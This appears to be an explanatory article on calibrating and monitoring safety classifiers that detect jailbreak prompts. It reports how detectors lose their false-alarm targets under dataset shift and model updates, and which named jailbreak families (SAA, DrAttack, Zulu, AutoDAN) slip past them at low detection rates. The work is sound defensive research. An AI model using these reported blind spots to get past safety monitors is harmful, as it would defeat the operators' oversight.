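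Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new source usually brings the FPR back to its target. It did so in every configuration that *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested, including one where the old threshold had flagged 79% of harmless inputs instead of 5%. When Alpman and Altun reset their thresholds on half of XSTest's safe prompts, every method had an FPR of about 5% on the other half, but detection rates at that FPR ranged from 6% to 86%.

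### High AUROC, few detections

With its threshold reset on ToxicChat, MTK still missed nearly all of some jailbreak families that it ranked well:

| Family and model | AUROC | Detected at the 5% budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN, Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |

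If the scores followed two normal curves with the same AUROC, MTK would detect about 55% of SAA prompts on Llama-3 at its actual FPR of 3.2%. But the real scores were bunched together below the threshold. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which meant flagging only 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts. The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, so the team also tried 850 different requests in the same format. MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama-3.

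Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish a ranking failure from an operating-point failure. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't score the attacks higher than harmless prompts. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, and HiddenDetect's was 0.090. In an operating-point failure, like MTK's on the same family, the attacks outscore most harmless prompts but stay below the threshold needed to control false alarms.

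The distinction helps to decide what to fix, but a badly chosen threshold isn't always the cause of an operating-point failure. If a family's prompts all have about the same score, a threshold low enough to catch them flags a share of harmless prompts equal to one minus the AUROC. For SAA on Llama-3, that would be about 8%. An operator who can accept at most 5% false positives can't use that threshold, so the detector's ranking among the highest scores still has to improve.

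At an FPR of 1%, the best internal detector was the linear probe on Llama-3, which caught 41.6% of prompts on average across the twelve families and had an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. On Llama-2, MTK caught 12.5% with an AUROC of 0.935, while a simple check of how improbable the text is caught 17.1% with an AUROC of 0.574. The simple check had the higher average because it caught every SAA prompt, but it did worse than MTK on the other eleven families taken together.

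Adding examples of a missed family to the detector can improve detection of that family, but sometimes reduces detection of others. The team replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the SAA format. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

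These rates measure the share of attack prompts caught, not the harm prevented. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm, so a missed prompt may lead to nothing dangerous. Some families had fewer than 50 prompts but count as much in the averages as families with 500.

### Datasets left out of training

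This kind of failure doesn't show up when the test set comes from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In standard cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training on the other 17, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

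Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. A probe can therefore learn that Enron emails are harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them, but none closed the gap.

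Part of the drop in AUROC may be a calibration problem, because the pooled figure compares scores from many probes, each trained with a different dataset held out, and their scales may not match. But the ranking within some datasets was also poor. Among the datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

The default threshold of 0.5 gave very different false-alarm rates on unfamiliar harmless sources. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 2.0% of OpenOrca prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails. An overall false-alarm rate would depend mostly on the share of emails in the test set.

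Over all the left-out datasets, the threshold with the highest F1 score was 0.01. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of malicious prompts. Flagging one more prompt with probability p of being malicious adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best F1 was 0.848, so the best threshold for calibrated scores would have been about 0.42. The much lower value of 0.01 means that many unfamiliar attacks got scores near zero. The 0.01 threshold isn't one to copy, because the best value for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 and Fomin needed the test labels to find it.

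Systems other than language models can also do worse on unfamiliar sources. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. They averaged an AUROC of 0.704 on the dataset that supplied their examples of normal footage and 0.499, no better than chance, on other datasets.

### A new model under the same probe

A probe's scores can change even if users send the same prompts, because updating the language model changes the activations the probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the underlying model while keeping the probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% FPR, fixed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

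You can easily reproduce this with normal curves. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, AUROC doesn't change, but an FPR of 1% becomes 15%. Scores can also fall. When Mistral's instruction-tuned model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but most of those were between a base model and its chat version, a bigger change than an operator would normally make. The other nine covered new releases of chat models and later training steps. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one, and those three failures are still too many for an operator to skip the check.

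The check is easy if the operator has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Across many layers of the first group of models, counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold identified 94% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%. Counting also raised a false alarm in 11% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target. However, the stored prompts all have to be harmless. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

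Resetting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic to keep the overall share of flagged prompts constant is riskier. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share of traffic from 1% to 5%, this method cut detection to between 21% and 32%. The extra attacks used up the fixed share of flags, so the threshold rose when it should have stayed the same.

### Keeping a threshold current

An operator can start by setting the threshold on harmless exchanges from their own product, or from the closest available substitute. The sample should cover the full range of lengths, since the Gemini probes failed worst on prompts much longer than those used to set their thresholds. It should also cover a long enough period. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied monitors that look for groups of accounts copying a model through its answers. With thresholds set on early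 weeks for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitors raised alarms in 12% of later weeks that had no attack. Resampling whole past weeks worked better than shuffling individual accounts, because shuffling destroys the clusters and trends in real traffic.

The operator can first run the classifier in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way for a month. Their figures also show why a public dataset isn't enough. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both systems refused less than intended, but they could have refused more.

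Shadow mode can also expose a mistake that no test set contains. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), an AI agent's monitor had a rule against repetitive boilerplate, which on the first day wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That is good evidence about false alarms, but little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a real problem.

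Once the system is live, the flag rate gives an estimate of the FPR with almost no extra work, because nearly all traffic is harmless. With 100,000 exchanges a day and an FPR of 1%, an operator should see about 1,000 flags a day, give or take 60. The new harmless inputs in the table would raise that to about 1,830, which the operator would notice on the first day. A wave of attacks could have the same effect, so reviewers need to label a sample of the flags to find the cause.

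An engineer who tests for a change every day at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a calibration test that limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses counters that rise with evidence of an increasing event rate and fall while the rate stays normal. Its test streams added a harmful family that grew to as much as 30% of traffic, which is far easier to detect than a few attacks among a million exchanges.

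The operator should also report error rates separately for each language, product and type of request, since an acceptable average can hide a high error rate in one group, such as the Enron emails. Each group needs a large enough sample of its own.

### Missed harm and adapting attackers

None of this monitoring reveals much about missed harm. In the table, the new attacks cut the TPR from 83% to 71%, but at 100,000 exchanges a day the system would raise only about one fewer flag a day, well within the normal variation of 60. Recalibrating on harmless traffic doesn't help, because it controls only false alarms. Labelling random traffic doesn't help much either, because harmful exchanges are too rare for reviewers to find many that way.

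Operators can keep a private set of labelled harmful prompts and rerun it after every update. Shire and Kim tried this with 47 to 99 prompts in each of three categories of harm, on models they had deliberately altered to weaken the probe in one category. In eight of the strongly altered models, detection of that category was still down by at least ten percentage points after a threshold reset. The private prompts revealed the problem in all eight, while checks based on AUROC and on harmless prompts missed it in at least five. But the researchers designed this test after seeing the results of the alterations. It also covers only the categories in the set, and works only while attackers don't know the prompts.

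Attackers also respond to the classifier. The statistical guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, and attackers have reason to look for inputs that don't. Tehabsim's team tested only published jailbreaks from people who weren't trying to evade the detector, so the reported detection rates are probably optimistic for a determined attacker. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding ways around defences that once worked, which is why they also pay people to attack their system. These attacks supply harmful examples that are very rare in ordinary traffic, but the operator has to keep commissioning new attacks as attackers' methods change.
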